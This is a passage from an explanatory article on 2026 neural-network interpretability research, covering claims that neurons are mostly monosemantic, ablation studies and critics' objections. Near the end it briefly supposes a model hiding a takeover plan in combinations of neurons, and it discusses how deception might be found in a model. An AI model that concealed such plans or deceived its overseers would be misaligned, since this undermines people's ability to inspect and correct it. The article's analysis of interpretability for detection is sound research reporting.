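The main strength of this reading is that it makes predictions about objects that are neither cats nor cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train, and says that round shapes inhibit the neuron. A common factor invented only to link cats and cars would give no reason to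 expect these responses.

Head Topics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. Only the explanation of why the neuron responds to both has changed.

Cammarata makes a similar case against the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. He and Chris Olah had taken this as a way of storing the car feature for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

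The retraining experiments matter more than either example because they test a cause. InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated concepts, the retrained network should still have mixed them, since it was the same size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for cars of every kind, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

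That is a problem for superposition as an account of InceptionV1. It applies less directly to language models, because text involves far more concepts than the image classes InceptionV1 has to tell apart. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

He proposes that most of the remaining mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

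Other neurons seemed to mix concepts because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things until Cammarata noticed that the next word in those cases was often "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at earlier words. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case from the essay. A neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and encoded URLs. When decoded, the URLs turned out to contain more "pr" words.

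### What the 90% counts

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He describes the audits as preliminary and says that models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

The contrast with 1.7% made the essay famous, but thezvi rightly objects that the two numbers measure different things. In the 2023 project, an explanation had to predict activations token by token. The new audits test whether the things that activate a pole share one main function, and they allow small offshoots.

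A second audit shows that most of the rise comes from the measurement. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model studied in 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. Because the model was the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Only the last 20 points or so could reflect better models, and even that comparison is rough because one figure counts neurons and the other counts poles.

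Counting poles also gives a higher percentage than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one function and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one function in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may do two unrelated things, one for each sign.

Cammarata says in a footnote that the result depends on the threshold for weak activations, and that including weaker ones brings in more related things. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

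The pentagon shows why this choice matters. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1.20 for feature 1 and 0.37 for each of features 2 and 5. An auditor who ignored activations below half the maximum would find that the neuron's positive pole represents only one feature, even though the network is in superposition by design. The negative pole would fail the audit because it responds equally to two features. A central question is therefore whether weak activations carry information that the model needs, which Goodfire's second publication examined.

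### Ablating the weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (10 November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and only a few experts run for any token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations in every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, which would make perplexity about 6% higher.

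The researchers estimate that, at least in this model, a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range of values. This partly answers the worry about thresholds, but average loss can rise only slightly even when the model gets much worse at some rare task.

Others have checked how far the finding generalises. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) points out that the 92.2% comes from one model and excludes an additional "shared" expert, which runs for every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts.

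The post measures the share of neurons that each of 23 open models must keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The models range from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen are dense, meaning every neuron runs for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the other three dense families. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest Gemma 3 still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Based on the models' published dimensions, that is about 14,000 neurons in the smallest and nearly 290,000 in the largest.

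Even the largest Gemma 3 needs almost three times the share reported for Qwen's experts. Part of the difference comes from how neurons are counted, because a mixture-of-experts model leaves out most of its neurons before the count begins. Either way, fully explaining a prediction would involve more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron held only one concept.

### Testing what neurons do and whether descriptions predict it

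Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's roles by what it does in the network. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output. They group these small circuits into clusters, which they call modes. Two texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both.

Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "tornado", which also ends in "ado". The paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which makes it more cautious than the essay.

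Research agents (language models that run experiments) then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions were useful for prediction.

In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. Random text makes the test fairly easy, as it did for the "sense" concepts in Suau and colleagues' first paper, because a random passage rarely has anything to do with Colorado. The judge could also raise many false alarms in ordinary use, where a neuron may rarely fire. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every real case it found.

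The simulation test is harder. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the ablated activations with values that a model predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible repair would undo 0.08 of that, 73% would be about 0.058. This is the most impressive of the results because a vague description shouldn't be enough to repair so much of the damage. The test also improves on the one from 2023, since it weights errors by how much they affect the model's predictions.

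In the last test, a model used each neuron's description to write text that would activate the neuron. The neurons fired more strongly on this text than anywhere in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but gives little evidence about what else might activate them.

All of this could in principle be true of any direction, even one nobody would think of as a unit. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions, which mix many neurons in random proportions, as baselines in their analysis of circuits and modes. If random directions also had one dominant mode, the method would find tidy modes everywhere and the neuron would have no special status. If they were jumbles, that would be good evidence that training aligns meanings with neurons. The 95% and 73% figures don't include this comparison, so they show that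 the descriptions work but not that neurons are better units than the alternatives.

### What a neuron adds

Most audits examine what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November, instead examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They answer three objections to using neurons to interpret models: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons (they accept this last point).

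Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It promotes the word "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is plainly polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has a single function if judged by its output. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron is easy to misread partly because it works only through its negative pole, so it promotes "John" by adding the opposite of its write vector.

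Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. At that rate, a circuit of 200 neurons would contain about two such cases. The finding covers only what a neuron contributes on a given occasion, so the same neuron could still respond to any number of unrelated subjects on different occasions. The John neuron, for example, responds to both passwords and the Bible, so someone who saw only that it was active couldn't tell which of the two the text was about.

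They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. This is plausible because every layer adds to the same stream. If the meaning changed from layer to layer, researchers would need a new dictionary for each one and couldn't compare a neuron in layer 5 with one in layer 25.

However, having the same meaning doesn't imply having the same effect. Todd and colleagues' function vectors had much less effect when added in late layers, where few layers remain to act on them.

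### Neel Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

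According to the essay, one neuron tracks how vindicated a shopper feels when a cheap product beats a more expensive one. Thezvi compares such neurons to German compound words. With descriptions this flexible, a clever enough auditor might find a common theme in almost anything, and language models are very good at finding themes.

Cammarata's essay already offers a partial reply. He doesn't think much depends on exactly what counts as one thing, and would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. He cares about why the meanings share a neuron, because researchers can learn the grouping if the meanings are similar in the network's computation, but not if the network packs them together arbitrarily. Tigges and colleagues go further by defining jobs through circuits, which depends less on whether a human sees the resemblance.

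That position is reasonable, but it changes the claim. "About 90% of poles have one main job" sounds like a measurement, so it needs an error rate. One could estimate this by mixing the top passages of two randomly chosen neurons, presenting them to the auditor as one neuron's, and counting how often the auditor finds one main job. The 90% figure would be convincing if that happened for 2% of the fakes, but would mean very little if it happened for half of them.

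Nanda's other objection would stand even if the 90% were right. He worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that their account is complete. In his example, as reported by Hindustan Times, the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Knowing what each neuron does on its own wouldn't reveal this. Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of neurons, and far more combinations of three or more.

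Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2% to 4% comes to between 66,000 and 131,000 poles. Someone looking for a hidden behaviour can't assume that it doesn't involve them.

Cammarata responds to this kind of worry by arguing that understanding compounds. He compares a network to a jigsaw or a crossword, where each solved part constrains the rest, and suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts one cares about. He calls the strongest version of this view, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative. Nobody has yet understood enough of a large model to find out. Hindustan Times considers it too early to say whether the approach will scale to the largest models. Although the essay promised more detail on Kimi K3, the sparsity figures in the companion paper come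 from one much smaller model.

The studies also differ in how much peer review they received. Arora and colleagues presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML, while Goodfire and Anthropic published theirs on their own websites. Head Topics quotes the South African academic Steven Boykey Sidley urging caution for this reason.

### One meaning per neuron, one neuron per concept

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, that wouldn't mean every concept has its own neuron. Neither claim implies the other, as an invented example about gender shows.

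| | One neuron for gender | Gender spread over many neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron has one meaning | One neuron responds to anything female and to nothing else | Separate neurons respond to "she", to mothers, to actresses and to women's names |
| Neurons have several meanings | One neuron responds to anything female, and also to ships and tax law | Many neurons each respond to some female words and to unrelated things |

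The 2026 audits are evidence about the rows of this table, while experiments that try to control gender with a few units depend on its columns. In the top right cell, an auditor would find only clean neurons, but ablating the clearest one would not remove the model's concept of a mother.

Language models seem to be closer to the right-hand column for most broad concepts. Even the circuit for singular and plural verbs, about as simple as a grammatical distinction gets, needed some 200 neurons. Cammarata's own account implies that broad concepts take more neurons in larger models. If a small network has a single neuron for all cars and a large one has separate neurons for specific cars, each neuron in the large network is easier to describe, but switching off cars in general means finding many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had considered the same kind of splitting for words in capitals.

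Cammarata makes this point about deception, which he considers a useful first label. He expects the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety and that people can only learn by looking. On this view, clean neurons exist, but there is probably not one for "deception".

Even if every neuron had a single meaning, the residual stream would still hold those meanings in superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream of 4,096 coordinates. At most 4,096 directions in that stream can be at right angles to each other, so the neurons' write vectors have to overlap, like the five directions of the pentagon.
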